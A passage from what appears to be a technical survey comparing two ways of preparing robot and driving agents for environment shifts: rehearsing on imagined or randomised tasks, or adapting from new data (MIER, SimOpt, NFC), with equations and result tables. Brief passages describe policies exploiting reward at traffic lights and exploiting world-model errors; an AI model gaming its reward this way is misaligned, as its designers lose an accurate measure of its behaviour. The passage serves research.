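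Several results support the objection. Garcin and colleagues' moss-and-lava experiment showed that levels that break the rules of the real task can make an agent worse. Choi and colleagues' policies lost about 15 points when the objects came from a different source. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, random episodes from a world model were no better for training than the original recordings, and in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uncontrolled simulation helped tool-using agents little or not at all. In these last two cases, the benefit appeared only when the practice was selected, either by a person or using a score.

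Researchers must also decide how often the learner should practise each event. People film tornadoes far more readily than ordinary traffic, so a model trained on their videos can't reliably estimate how common tornadoes are. Too much practice on rare events could make a car too cautious when it can't detect the current conditions, as in Jiang and colleagues' icy-road example.

Zhang and colleagues largely accept the point about stable settings. Their claim is narrower: an agent that will have to adapt when the rules change needs practice with changing rules, and more goals under the same rules won't provide it. Even for a single known environment $E_0$, they recommend training on a neighbourhood of it,

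$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p_{\text{loc}}(E \mid E_0)}\big[\text{return of } \pi \text{ in } E\big],$$

where $p_{\text{loc}}$ produces variants that differ in layout, objects or appearance but keep the basic way of interacting. This brings the approach close to DiAMetR's, with a designer's controlled changes in place of a distance limit.

They also propose a way to combine breadth with reliability. Ordinary code sets the rules of the environment and checks whether the agent has succeeded, while a language model fills in content such as the text of web pages. The code makes each environment repeatable and its rewards testable, which isn't guaranteed when a model generates the whole environment.

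By Zhang and colleagues' standard, though, most of the experiments so far change an environment's content but not its rules. A new background or an unfamiliar screwdriver doesn't change what happens when the gripper closes. The injected tool errors in *Qwen-AgentWorld* come closest to changing the rules. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for robots, which would mean training a policy in a generated world with heavier objects or more slippery floors and then measuring how well it works on a real robot that faces the same change.

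## Adapting to the new environment from its own data

Instead of rehearsing for a change, an agent can wait for it to happen and learn from it. One reason to do this is the number of possible changes. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) simulates a humanoid robot with 39 physical parameters, such as masses, friction and joint damping. If each one could only be normal or abnormal, there would be about 550 billion combinations. No agent can practise them all, but a robot that drives for a few seconds with a broken axle may collect enough data to tell which wheel has failed.

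Training on too wide a range of simulated conditions can also stop an agent from learning. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. The arm learned the task when the position had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it learned only to reach for the handle. In another task, where the arm swings a peg into a hole, wide ranges produced many pegs too big for the hole.

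### Continuing to train

The simplest way to adapt is to keep training the meta-policy on the new task. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested this on out-of-support shifts. The adapted agent scores 0 if it does no better than an untrained network, and 1 if it does as well as an agent trained from scratch on the new task with the same budget.

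| Shift | variBAD, fixed weights | variBAD, further training | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in a new part of a circle, reward at every step | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| The same, reward only near the goal | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Cheetah, new range of speeds | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cheetah, from target speeds to directions | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| From cheetah to ant or the reverse | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

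VariBAD recovered on most of the shifts with further training, even though its fixed weights were nearly useless there. A score near 1 means only that the agent reached that performance within a large training budget, not that it adapted quickly.

The second row shows the main weakness of waiting for data from the new environment. The agent trained with MAML kept searching where the goals had been in training, found no reward, and so had nothing to learn from. Imagined tasks are most useful in this situation.

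Adaptation can also make a policy worse. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) reports that MAML's update lowered the cheetah's return at target speeds between 0.6 and 1.1, where the starting policy performed best.

### How MIER relabels old experience

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) presents MIER, a method meant to make better use of a small amount of new data. MIER first adapts a model of the task, then uses that model to train the policy.

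The model is adapted first because its predictions are easier to correct in a few updates than a critic's value estimates. A critic learns the value of a state from its estimate for the next state, so each round of updates passes information about a reward back by only one step. In a 200-step episode, a reward at the end could take 200 rounds to affect the estimate for the first state.

Before deployment, MIER trains two networks:

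1. **The task model** predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a task latent $z$. VariBAD gets its latent from an encoder, but MIER finds it by gradient descent:

$$z' = z - \alpha\,\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s', r \mid s, a, z)\big].$$

The expectation is over a small batch of data from one task, and the quantity in brackets is large when the model assigned a low probability to what happened. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and the starting latent $z$ so that the model can predict other data from the same task after two such steps.

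2. **The policy** receives the state and the adapted latent $z'$. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, since the latent already identifies the task.

When a new task arrives, MIER continues as follows:

3. **Collect** 200 or 400 steps of experience, which is one or two episodes.
4. **Adapt the model** with 10 or 20 gradient steps on the latent. For some task families, another 100 steps adjust all the model's weights. A fifth of the new data is held back for checking, and MIER generates nothing until the model's error on it is low enough.
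5. **Relabel old experience.** MIER takes states from the training tasks, picks an action for each with the current policy, and has the adapted model predict the next state and reward. If only the rewards differ between tasks, it keeps the recorded actions and next states and changes just the rewards.
6. **Train the policy** on the relabelled data, along with a little real data from the new task.

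Suppose a cheetah practised running at a target speed of 1 metre per second, and its reward was the negative of the gap between its speed and the target. A recorded step at 1.4 metres per second earned −0.4. If data from the new environment indicate a target of 2.7 metres per second, MIER relabels that step with a reward of −1.3, so training on the old recording now pushes the cheetah to run faster.

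MIER also trains on an imagined task, but generates it after collecting evidence of the shift. Latent Dynamics Mixture generates its imagined tasks beforehand, so the agent needs no training at test time. Like TAVT, MIER limits the build-up of errors by predicting only one step from each recorded state.

An earlier method, MQL, reweights old experience instead of relabelling it. Mendonca and colleagues object that reweighting works only if the old transitions are possible in the new task. DiAMetR's reweighting of training tasks has a similar limit.

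### Faster running and reversed joints

Mendonca and colleagues tested MIER on five out-of-support shifts, with three training runs each. In two of the shifts, some of the robot's joints respond to commands in reverse.

| Task family | Training tasks | Test tasks | Steps of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah speed, medium | 0 to 2.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s | 200 |
| Cheetah speed, hard | 0 to 1.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s | 200 |
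| Ant direction | three quarters of a circle | the remaining quarter | 400 |
| Cheetah, reversed joints | 3 of the first 5 joints | the sixth joint and 2 others | 400 |
| Ant, reversed joints | 4 of the first 7 joints | the eighth joint and 3 others | 400 |

MIER tied with MQL on the medium cheetah task and had the highest return on the other four. Its lead was large on the ant direction task. Every method did worse as the test tasks moved further from the training tasks.

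Relabelling helped on both the speed and joint tasks. On the ant with reversed joints, adapting only the latent did about as well as PEARL, an encoder-based method that keeps its weights fixed. Adding relabelling then raised the return, so evidently a correct latent is not enough if the policy has never learned to act on it.

These tasks suit MIER because almost any movement reveals something about the target speed or the reversed joints. A hidden goal that gives no reward until the robot finds it would be much harder to identify from 200 steps.

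### Moving a simulator toward reality

MIER adapts a learned model, but the same idea works with an ordinary simulator. SimOpt, the method that Chebotar and colleagues introduced, starts with a Gaussian distribution over the simulator's parameters and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulations drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy three times on the real robot.
3. Run it in simulation with thousands of different parameter settings, and measure how far each simulated trajectory is from the real ones.
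4. Move the distribution toward the settings that gave the closest match.

If $\xi$ stands for the parameters and $p_i$ for their distribution in round $i$, the last step solves

$$\min_{p_{i+1}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{i+1}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i)\le\epsilon.$$

$D$ is a weighted sum of the absolute and squared differences between the two trajectories. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the new distribution close to the one the policy trained on, because the policy may behave erratically far outside it. DiAMetR also limits how far its distribution can move, but its distribution moves toward tasks the agent does badly at, whereas SimOpt's moves toward tasks that look like the real one.

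SimOpt needs no reward signal from the real robot and doesn't have to measure every relevant part of the scene. In the peg task, the peg hangs from a soft rope. The system tracked the peg and the arm's joints but not the bend of the rope, and still found settings for the simulated rope that worked.

Before the updates, the robot missed the hole with the peg and lost its grip on the drawer handle. After two rounds, or six real runs, it got the peg into the hole in 18 of 20 trials. It opened the drawer in 20 of 20 trials after one round. Larger shifts took more rounds in simulation, where SimOpt needed three when the cabinet moved by 15 centimetres and five when it moved by 22.

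SimOpt can only adjust parameters that the simulator has. If the real robot has a fault that no setting reproduces, the best match may still be poor. Chebotar and colleagues suggested replacing the Gaussian with a more complex generative model, and later work has done so.

### A learned generator for a broken wheel

Neural Fidelity Calibration (NFC), by Yu and Liu, trains a generator to infer simulation parameters from recorded movement. The generator is a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random noise into parameter settings in a few steps. It trains on a million simulated two-second recordings, each paired with the parameters that produced it. Given two seconds of real driving, it outputs a range of parameter settings that could explain the movement.

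It also generates two corrections to the simulator. One is the difference between simulated and real motion that remains after calibration, and the other is the error in the robot's own terrain map, a 128 by 128 grid of heights. The policy then trains on simulations that include both.

NFC adapts only when a detector finds that the last two seconds of driving differ from normal. A second policy, which never controls the robot, can narrow the range of generated settings. Without it, the simulated robot might spend its short training time sliding on almost frictionless ground and earn little reward.

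Yu and Liu drove a wheeled robot with a broken front-left axle over snow, mud and wet grass. NFC estimated near-zero damping for the front-left wheel, as expected for a wheel that spins freely. Each controller made 27 attempts at a figure-eight course on rough ground.

| Controller | Success on rough ground |
|---|---|
| NFC | 70% |
| NFC, physical parameters only | 52% |
| BayesSim, an earlier calibration method | 48% |
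| CMA-ES, a search for the best-fitting parameters | 44% |
| TD-MPC2, a learned dynamics model | 41% |
| Falco, a conventional planner | 30% |
| Fine-tuning on the real data alone | 26% |

The same few seconds of data were far more useful for correcting a simulator than for training the policy directly. The gain from modelling the simulator's errors is less certain, since the success rates of 70% and 52% represent 19 and 14 successes out of 27. All the controllers succeeded every time on flat laboratory floors. The comparison doesn't include the pretrained policy without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well pretraining alone would have worked.

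### Correcting a world model

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that gradient descent can update a learned world model's weights directly on real data, while SimOpt has to search for parameter settings by trial and error. The learned model is easier to correct in this respect.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a video model to help train a robot policy on tasks such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. In each of two rounds, a real robot made 50 attempts at each of five kinds of task. They used these attempts to correct the video model, generated 500 more attempts per kind with it, and trained the policy to imitate the successful ones. The trained policy's success rate was 39.2 percentage points higher than the starting policy's, and 11.6% better than that of a policy trained only on the successful real attempts.

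Failed attempts were important for training the video model. When trained only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding the robot's own attempts to the training data reduced this to one.

In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether continued correction helps by freezing the world model in one version of their method. A robot practising throwing a ball into a bucket started with a 25.6% success rate. After eight hours it reached 40.0% with a model that kept learning from real throws, but only 26.7% with the frozen one. The gap was smaller for pulling blocks from a tower, where the robot reached 69.3% with the updated model and 64.7% with the frozen one. The policy keeps reaching situations that the original model has little data on, so a single correction at the start may not last.

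### Counting the steps

Published figures allow a rough comparison of what each side pays. The tasks differ, so only the orders of magnitude mean much.

| Method and task | Steps before the shift | Steps after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| AdMRL, four simulated robots | 0.4 or 0.8 million | none, if it knows the new reward function |
| DiAMetR, ant | 137 million | 100,000 to choose a policy |
| MIER, cheetah speed | 1.5 million | 200 |
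| MIER, ant with reversed joints | 2.5 million | 400 |
| SimOpt, peg | millions, in simulation | about 900 |
| Soft actor-critic, point robot | none | more than 1 million |

At 25 steps a second, the rate of NFC's recordings, MIER's 400 steps would take 16 seconds of real time, DiAMetR's 100,000 over an hour, and a million 11 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot. MIER therefore seems to need far fewer steps and far less time than DiAMetR, but DiAMetR's ant gets no reward until it reaches a hidden goal. DiAMetR also needs its 100,000 steps only once per task distribution, while MIER has to retrain its policy for every new task.

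AdMRL is the best case for training on imagined tasks because its reward formula is known and its dynamics are fixed. Lin and colleagues found that its return before collecting any data on a test task was often very close to its return afterwards, so waiting for data would have gained little.

The count also leaves out the time and risk each step involves. A simulated step takes a little computing time, but a real one can break the robot or injure someone. VLAW's two rounds took 500 real attempts, and people had to reset the scene between attempts. SimOpt spent about 7 minutes retraining before each set of peg trials and 22 minutes for the drawer. Even NFC needs two seconds of abnormal driving before it can respond, and a walking robot on ice may fall sooner. Rehearsal avoids these problems if it covered the right change; otherwise, the agent still has to adapt.

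### Preparing to adapt

Most of the successful methods combine advance preparation with adaptation to data from the new environment. MIER meta-trains its model so that a few gradient steps are enough to adapt it, and NFC trains its generator and detector in simulation before anything breaks. Preparation can also reduce the data needed to recognise a task. In *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* (2021), PEARL needed three episodes, or 480 steps, to reach a 100% success rate on two families of simulated tasks, while MAML used 3,200 steps and succeeded 45% of the time on one family and 25% on the other.

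*MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model with meta-reinforcement learning. It also partly answers the objection that there are too many changes to rehearse. If a task consists of independent parts, such as five rooms with a hidden goal in each, the agent can learn the distribution of each part separately. For a smooth distribution with one unknown number per room, halving the paper's bound on regret then takes roughly 8 times as many training tasks, rather than the 128 times needed if the five numbers are treated as one problem. Learning the parts separately doesn't help when they interact, as a broken wheel and a slippery slope do.

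Adapting also changes the policy permanently. Yu and Liu note that NFC's robot doesn't automatically regain its earlier behaviour if it returns to earlier conditions. They suggest keeping a separate policy for each set of conditions and using the calibration to choose among them. This would resemble DiAMetR's choice among prepared policies, but could take two seconds of driving instead of hundreds of trial episodes.

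## Whether a model of the training tasks can represent the shift that arrives

MIER and NFC use data from the new environment to learn what has changed. An agent that trains beforehand on imagined tasks depends instead on the model that generates them, which has usually learned only from the training tasks. Imagined tasks help if the model can generate the change that eventually occurs, or something close enough to it.

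### What a task latent leaves out

Suppose a robot trains on tasks in which the goal moves but the floor is always dry. Friction is the same in every trajectory, so a latent coordinate for it wouldn't reduce the prediction error, and any information the coordinate carried would raise the KL penalty. Training therefore leaves a spare coordinate at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every task, and the decoder's output stops depending on it.

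When the decoder supplies only rewards, the latent can't change the floor, because the simulator determines how the robot moves. A larger uncertainty set doesn't help, because the tasks DiAMetR's adversary finds will have different goals but the same dry floor, however far it moves the latent distribution.

Large datasets have gaps too. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) criticises models that learn to imitate recorded traffic, because they can only be as good as the recordings. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, contains very few cyclists and few labels for traffic signals.

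This limit applies to effects, not to their physical causes. If the robot's mass varied in training, a latent may control how quickly the robot speeds up. A slippery floor also makes it speed up more slowly, so "heavier" might be a fair stand-in for "slippery" until the robot has to brake. Zhang and colleagues define a distance between environments that depends only on what an agent could observe:

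$$d_{\text{beh}}(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(\tau \mid \pi, E),\; P(\tau \mid \pi, E')\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\Pi$ is a set of test policies. The distance between two environments is the largest difference that any of these policies can reveal. For example, running and braking can reveal the difference between a waxed floor and a dry one, while standing still can't. If the distance is zero, the two environments are the same for the agent, even if their code or physics differ. A generator therefore needs to reproduce a change's effects on the agent's experience. A latent can do that for an unfamiliar cause only if some familiar cause had similar effects.

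### Distance in the latent space

Even when a latent represents the right property, a limit on latent distance says little about how different the imagined tasks are. DiAMetR measures the divergence from the training distribution, a unit Gaussian, to the adversary's Gaussian. In one dimension, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the adversary, it equals

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(0,1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\big) = \ln\sigma + \frac{1+\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

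KL divergence is not symmetric, so the table also gives the cost in the reverse direction.

| Change to the latent distribution | Cost in DiAMetR's direction | Cost in reverse | Chance of a latent beyond ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Double the spread | 0.32 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Move the mean by one standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16% |
| Halve the spread | 0.81 | 0.32 | almost 0 |

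The direction in which DiAMetR measures divergence penalizes widening the distribution less than abandoning the original tasks. DiAMetR's largest limit, 0.8, allows a spread of about 3.5, compared with about 2 in the reverse direction. Moving the mean by two standard deviations without widening the distribution gives a divergence of 2, but an adversary that also widens it can move the mean almost that far within the 0.8 limit. Divergences add across independent dimensions, so the same limit allows the adversary to double the spread in two dimensions but not in three.

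These numbers have no physical units. The decoder alone determines whether a latent of 3 means a goal 10 centimetres further away or one across the room. Suppose goal distances in training are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, as for DiAMetR's ant, and a single latent number encodes the distance. Two decoders might convert that number to a distance as follows.

| Latent | Decoder that reproduces the training distribution exactly | Straight-line decoder, 0.25 + 0.15z |
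|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.70 |

A model that fits the training tasks more closely can be worse at generating new ones. The exact decoder maps the whole bell curve of latents into the training range, so no goal exceeds 0.5. Even an adversary with no limit could only push goals toward the two ends of that range. The straight-line decoder fits the training distribution less well, but it reaches the hardest test band, 0.65 to 0.7. Any given move counts equally against the adversary's limit under both decoders.

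Measuring the divergence between the tasks themselves wouldn't solve this. In DiAMetR's direction, replacing a share $m$ of the training tasks with tasks that never occurred in training gives a divergence of $-\ln(1-m)$, whatever the new tasks are. A limit of 0.8 would let the adversary replace 55% of the training tasks, and goals just outside the old range would give the same divergence as goals on the roof. In the reverse direction, any task that never occurred in training makes the divergence infinite, which rules out every out-of-support shift. Ajay and colleagues first state their assumption about the test distribution in the reverse direction, then use DiAMetR's direction in their objective and algorithm.

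They also concede that the shape of the uncertainty set matters. If the divergence reflects natural variation badly, they write, the robust policy has to prepare for too many tasks and may adapt more slowly. They mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative, which accounts for how far apart tasks are but requires a definition of the distance between two tasks, such as the bisimulation metric in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*.

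### What the designers built in

DiAMetR did imagine goals outside the training circle, and its appendix helps to explain how. For tasks that differ in their rewards, the encoder doesn't process the whole trajectory. It receives only the average of the states in which the robot earned a reward:

$$\bar h = \frac{\sum_t r_t s_t}{\sum_t r_t}.$$

For a robot that has found its goal, this average is roughly the goal's position. The decoder turns the latent into an estimated position $\hat h(z)$, and a fixed formula produces the reward:

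$$r_\omega(s, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert m \odot (s - \hat h(z)) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The mask $m$ selects which parts of the state affect the reward, and $\sigma$ is a learned width. The reward is a bump with a single peak, so this decoder, unlike an ordinary one, always produces exactly one goal. The latent determines the goal's position, which is all the network has to extrapolate.

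When Ajay and colleagues replaced this model with an ordinary variational autoencoder, DiAMetR did worse on the test tasks. They say the structure helps the model extrapolate. The learned part of the generator was evidently not enough on its own, even though these tasks differ only in the location of a single goal.

The model for dynamics contains a similar assumption. It predicts the next state as

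$$s_{t+1} = p_\omega(s_t, a_t) + Wz,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. The latent adds the same push at every step, whatever the robot is doing. That describes a steady wind, which is the only dynamics shift in the experiments, but it doesn't describe ice. Suppose a command that normally moves the robot 1 metre moves it only 0.6 metres on ice. The correction is −0.4 when the robot moves right and +0.4 when it moves left, so no single added term fits both.

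Instead of a bump, Lee and Chung's method relies on decoder dropout, which also stops the decoder from tying rewards to the training cells. In both cases, the designers knew what kind of shift to expect and chose a model that could produce it.

### The regret bound after a shift

Rimon and colleagues apply their regret bound, $2C_{\max}T$ times the L1 error, to test tasks drawn from the training distribution. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies when the real distribution has shifted.

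Suppose 30% of the real tasks have zero probability under the model. The two distributions differ by 0.3 on those tasks. The model spreads its whole probability of 1 over the other tasks, which really account for only 0.7, so the distributions differ by at least another 0.3 there. The L1 error is at least 0.6, and the bound is at least

$$2 \times 0.6 \times C_{\max}T = 1.2\,C_{\max}T.$$

If costs lie between 0 and $C_{\max}$, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. If costs can be negative, the largest possible regret is $2C_{\max}T$, and the bound rules out at most the top 40% of the range of possible regrets.

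A more direct argument gives a slightly stronger result. If the model is exactly right about the other 70% of tasks, the policy is optimal on them, and with non-negative costs its regret is at most $0.3\,C_{\max}T$. It reaches this bound if it fails completely on every missing task while a better policy would have solved them all at zero cost. The agent is therefore guaranteed to keep its performance only on the tasks the model covers.

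Collecting more training tasks doesn't change this, because they come from the old distribution. Kernel density estimation helps somewhat near the edges. Its bell curves never quite reach zero, so a goal slightly outside the range keeps some probability. But if the task description lists only the goal's angle, the model can't assign any probability to a slippery floor.

### Tests that move the parameter the generator varies

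Most experiments on imagined tasks can't reveal these limits, because the test changes the same quantity that varied in training. Lee and Chung moved goals in both training and testing. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* varied body mass and tested on other masses. DiAMetR generated its training and test tasks from the same formula, which takes a distance and an angle, and changed only the distribution of the distance.

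Such a test measures whether the agent can go further along a dimension that varied in training. That is useful to know, and several methods fail at it, but the test doesn't measure how the agent handles a change in a dimension that was constant in training.

The same problem affects work that aims at real robots. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics, and another trained with the mass, the inertia and the motors' response times each scaled by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 1,000 episodes with randomised physics, the second policy earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for the first. The paper presents this as a check on whether randomisation can help move policies to real hardware, but the comparison used no real quadrotor. It shows only that training with randomised physics helps in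 a simulator whose physics is also randomised.

A fairer test would change something the generator's designers didn't choose. Tests on real robots come close, because a real room differs from a simulated one in many ways that nobody lists. But most of this evidence comes from hand-designed randomisation, so it bears more on imagined variety in general than on learned task latents. Latent Dynamics Mixture, VariBAD Dream and DiAMetR were all tested in simulation.

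### Simulated variety and a real robot

In the largest study of this kind, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. They trained a version of the OpenVLA policy only on simulated demonstrations, 100 for each of five tasks, such as ringing a bell or stacking two bowls. They varied different features of the scene in each version of the training data.

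They then tested every policy twice without further training, first in simulated scenes with unfamiliar versions of the same features, and then on a real robot with changes to the tablecloth, lights, clutter, objects and their positions. The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks.

| What varied in training | Shifted simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
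| Distracting objects | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

On average, simulated variety predicted which policies would do better in reality. The order is the same in both columns, and it stays the same when the three other combinations the researchers tested are included.

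The simulated tests predicted a policy's success on the robot less reliably. With all five features varied, success at stacking bowls was 65% in simulation and 63% on the robot, and the two results were also within five points of each other for the bell task and a cup-placing task. But success fell from 52% in simulation to 24% on the robot for handling two bottles, and from 49% to 11.5% for hitting a block with a hammer. One possible reason is that the five features change what the robot sees and where things are, but not how objects behave when it grips or strikes them. Stacking bowls also needs a good grip, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

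Surprisingly, varying the table height and camera position in training helped more than varying the lighting, background and clutter, even though the real tests deliberately changed the last three and not the first two. Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation forces the policy to connect its visual input more closely with its movements. A real camera also never sits exactly where the simulated one did, so varying the camera position may have prepared the policy for this unplanned mismatch.

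Reinforcement learning in simulation raised average success on the real robot from 5.6% to 33.4% even without randomised scenes, and adding them raised it to 42.8%. The policy trained with randomised scenes succeeded 70.8% of the time in shifted simulation, so the simulated test overstated its real success by 28 points.

How much variety helps also depends on the simulator. *DISCOVERSE* (2025) compares real-robot success for policies trained in four simulators, with and without random changes to the training images. The changes blended in snippets of internet video and altered colours and brightness.

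| Simulator | Original images | Randomised images |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 6% | 10.5% |
| MuJoCo | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| SplatSim | 44% | 68% |
| DISCOVERSE | 55% | 86.5% |

The randomisation added 31.5 points in the most realistic simulator and 4.5 in the least realistic one. Policies trained in RoboTwin never closed a laptop or picked up a kiwifruit, with or without randomisation. DISCOVERSE's developers ran this comparison, so its ranking of the simulators deserves some caution. Still, the results suggest that randomised images can't make up for a simulator's more basic errors.

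### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Driving policies can be tested on recorded traffic, which the designers of a training generator didn't create. *TerraZero* takes only road maps from real data. It fills them with random parked cars, crashes, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians, and varies the vehicles' sizes and handling. The driving policy trains by reinforcement learning among copies of itself and scripted road users, without human demonstrations.

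A single policy scored 94.2 out of 100 on a benchmark of common situations from recorded drives, slightly ahead of the previous best of 93.8. On InterPlan, a benchmark that rewrites recorded scenes into rare and difficult ones, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the next best planner. InterPlan's rare events include construction zones, accidents and jaywalkers, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge resemble scenes the policy had practised. They credit that practice for the gain. The result is good evidence for rehearsing events that engineers can name in advance, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle an event they didn't anticipate.

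Left-hand traffic is a better test of that. One policy trained only on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right, and no setting in its training switched the side of the road. On recorded scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it scored 0.747 for realism, a measure of how closely simulated vehicles match recorded human driving. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.

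The policy's inputs and reward probably made this shift small. It receives the lanes as structured data, not camera images, and its reward depends on following the lane it is in, so a left-hand road is just another arrangement of lanes. Wu and colleagues credit the random variation in vehicle handling and the training on many different reward settings, but they don't compare the policy with one trained without these.

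The same problem affects a broader claim by Wu and colleagues, who conclude that transfer depends on the randomisation and not on the source of the maps. They trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each on all the others. Average realism ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731, and a policy trained on just five synthetic towns was almost as good as those trained on real maps. Safety in Las Vegas was poor for every policy, including the one trained only there. These results support the claim that transfer doesn't depend on the source of the maps, but they can't show that it depends on the randomisation, because all five policies used the same kind.

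These tests use recorded roads and traffic but simulated vehicle physics. Wu and colleagues list tyre friction and suspension among the differences from real vehicles that randomisation alone doesn't fully resolve.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that trained among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On two outside benchmarks, they fell short of Gigaflow, an earlier and larger self-play system, probably in part because they relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. A policy that meets mostly copies of itself gets little practice with drivers who don't give way, and a new map doesn't add any. Unfamiliar drivers were only part of the problem, since the policies also ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic lights.

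### What known structure and wider data can add

Supporters of imagined tasks can answer that designers often know how tasks will differ. A warehouse robot will face new shelf positions and heavier boxes, and its engineers can build both into the generator. In such cases, DiAMetR's bump is a sensible use of what designers know, and AdMRL goes further by using the exact reward formula.

This answer weakens the case for learning the generator. Learned generators were supposed to spare engineers from guessing which properties would matter. If the decoder needs the right structure before it can extrapolate, engineers must make that guess when they design the network instead of when they choose the simulator's settings. Learning still helps in other ways, such as finding where goals usually lie or which combinations of settings are plausible.

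Pretrained models are different because they learn from far more than the agent's own tasks. Zhang and colleagues agree that such models cover more kinds of environment than hand-written programs, but add that each model needs its own checks for validity and control. Broader data extends what a generator can represent, but limits remain. For example, Choi and colleagues' policies did worse with objects from a different 3D generator.

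Imagined tasks may also be useful without resembling real ones. Jin and colleagues describe the usual aim of domain randomisation as making the training distribution wide enough to contain the real one, rather than to match it. Some of their results suggest that unrealistic variety can help too. When they changed the simulated background at every step instead of once per episode, average success on the real robot rose from 15.4% to 21.0%. Moving the camera at every step raised it from 20.8% to 26.7%. A policy trained with a tablecloth whose pattern changes several times a second learns to ignore the tablecloth, even though no real one changes like this.

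*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports a similar effect for a humanoid robot that opens doors using camera images. In unfamiliar scenes, the robot succeeded 5% to 20% of the time after training on plain grey objects, and 81% to 86% after training with realistic textures and varied lighting. It succeeded 66% to 70% of the time after training with flat random colours and varied lighting, although few real doors look like that.

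In these cases, the agent learned a habit that carried over, such as ignoring the background. Lee and Chung's robot likewise learned from inexact reward maps to keep searching beyond the familiar places. An imagined task can therefore help with a change it doesn't represent if both require the same behaviour.

It can also teach the wrong behaviour, as Garcin and colleagues found when generated levels broke the link between moss and the goal. Some changes require behaviour that no familiar task rewards. A robot with a broken front axle has to steer against the pull of its disabled wheel, and practice at ignoring tablecloths or searching more widely won't teach it that.

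## Errors in imagined tasks and how agents exploit them

An imagined task can contain the right kind of change and still be wrong in detail. A model might correctly make a wet floor slippery but let the robot turn more sharply than any real robot could. A policy trained on this task may come to depend on those turns. Earning a high return by relying on the model's errors is called model exploitation.

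Errors are most dangerous when the model supplies the next state, because the agent can gain reward from a wrong one. When the model supplies only the rewards, an oddly placed goal usually leads to nothing worse than some wasted or misleading practice.

### How small errors grow

A world model makes a long prediction by taking its own output as the next input. Suppose a model's prediction of a robot's position picks up a new error of 1 millimetre at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor $L$. After $T$ steps the error in millimetres is

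$$e_T = 1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}.$$

| Factor $L$ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 57 mm | 1.16 m |

The factor is below 1 for a robot that keeps steering back to a line, because each correction removes part of the error. Collisions tend to push the factor above 1, because a ball that hits a block slightly off-centre leaves in a different direction.

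*PrimeSim* (2026) explains another weakness of video models, which usually train on clean recordings of what came before but in use have to continue from their own imperfect images. PrimeSim therefore also trains its model on video that the model generated itself, first in short clips and then over whole episodes.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far its own video model drifted from recordings of a simulated robot arm. A standard score of visual difference rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512, so the error grew more slowly than the video's length. But a small visual error can still determine whether a task succeeds, because, as *PlayWorld* (2026) notes, slight mistakes in the timing or force of a contact can change the outcome.

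### Why training finds the errors

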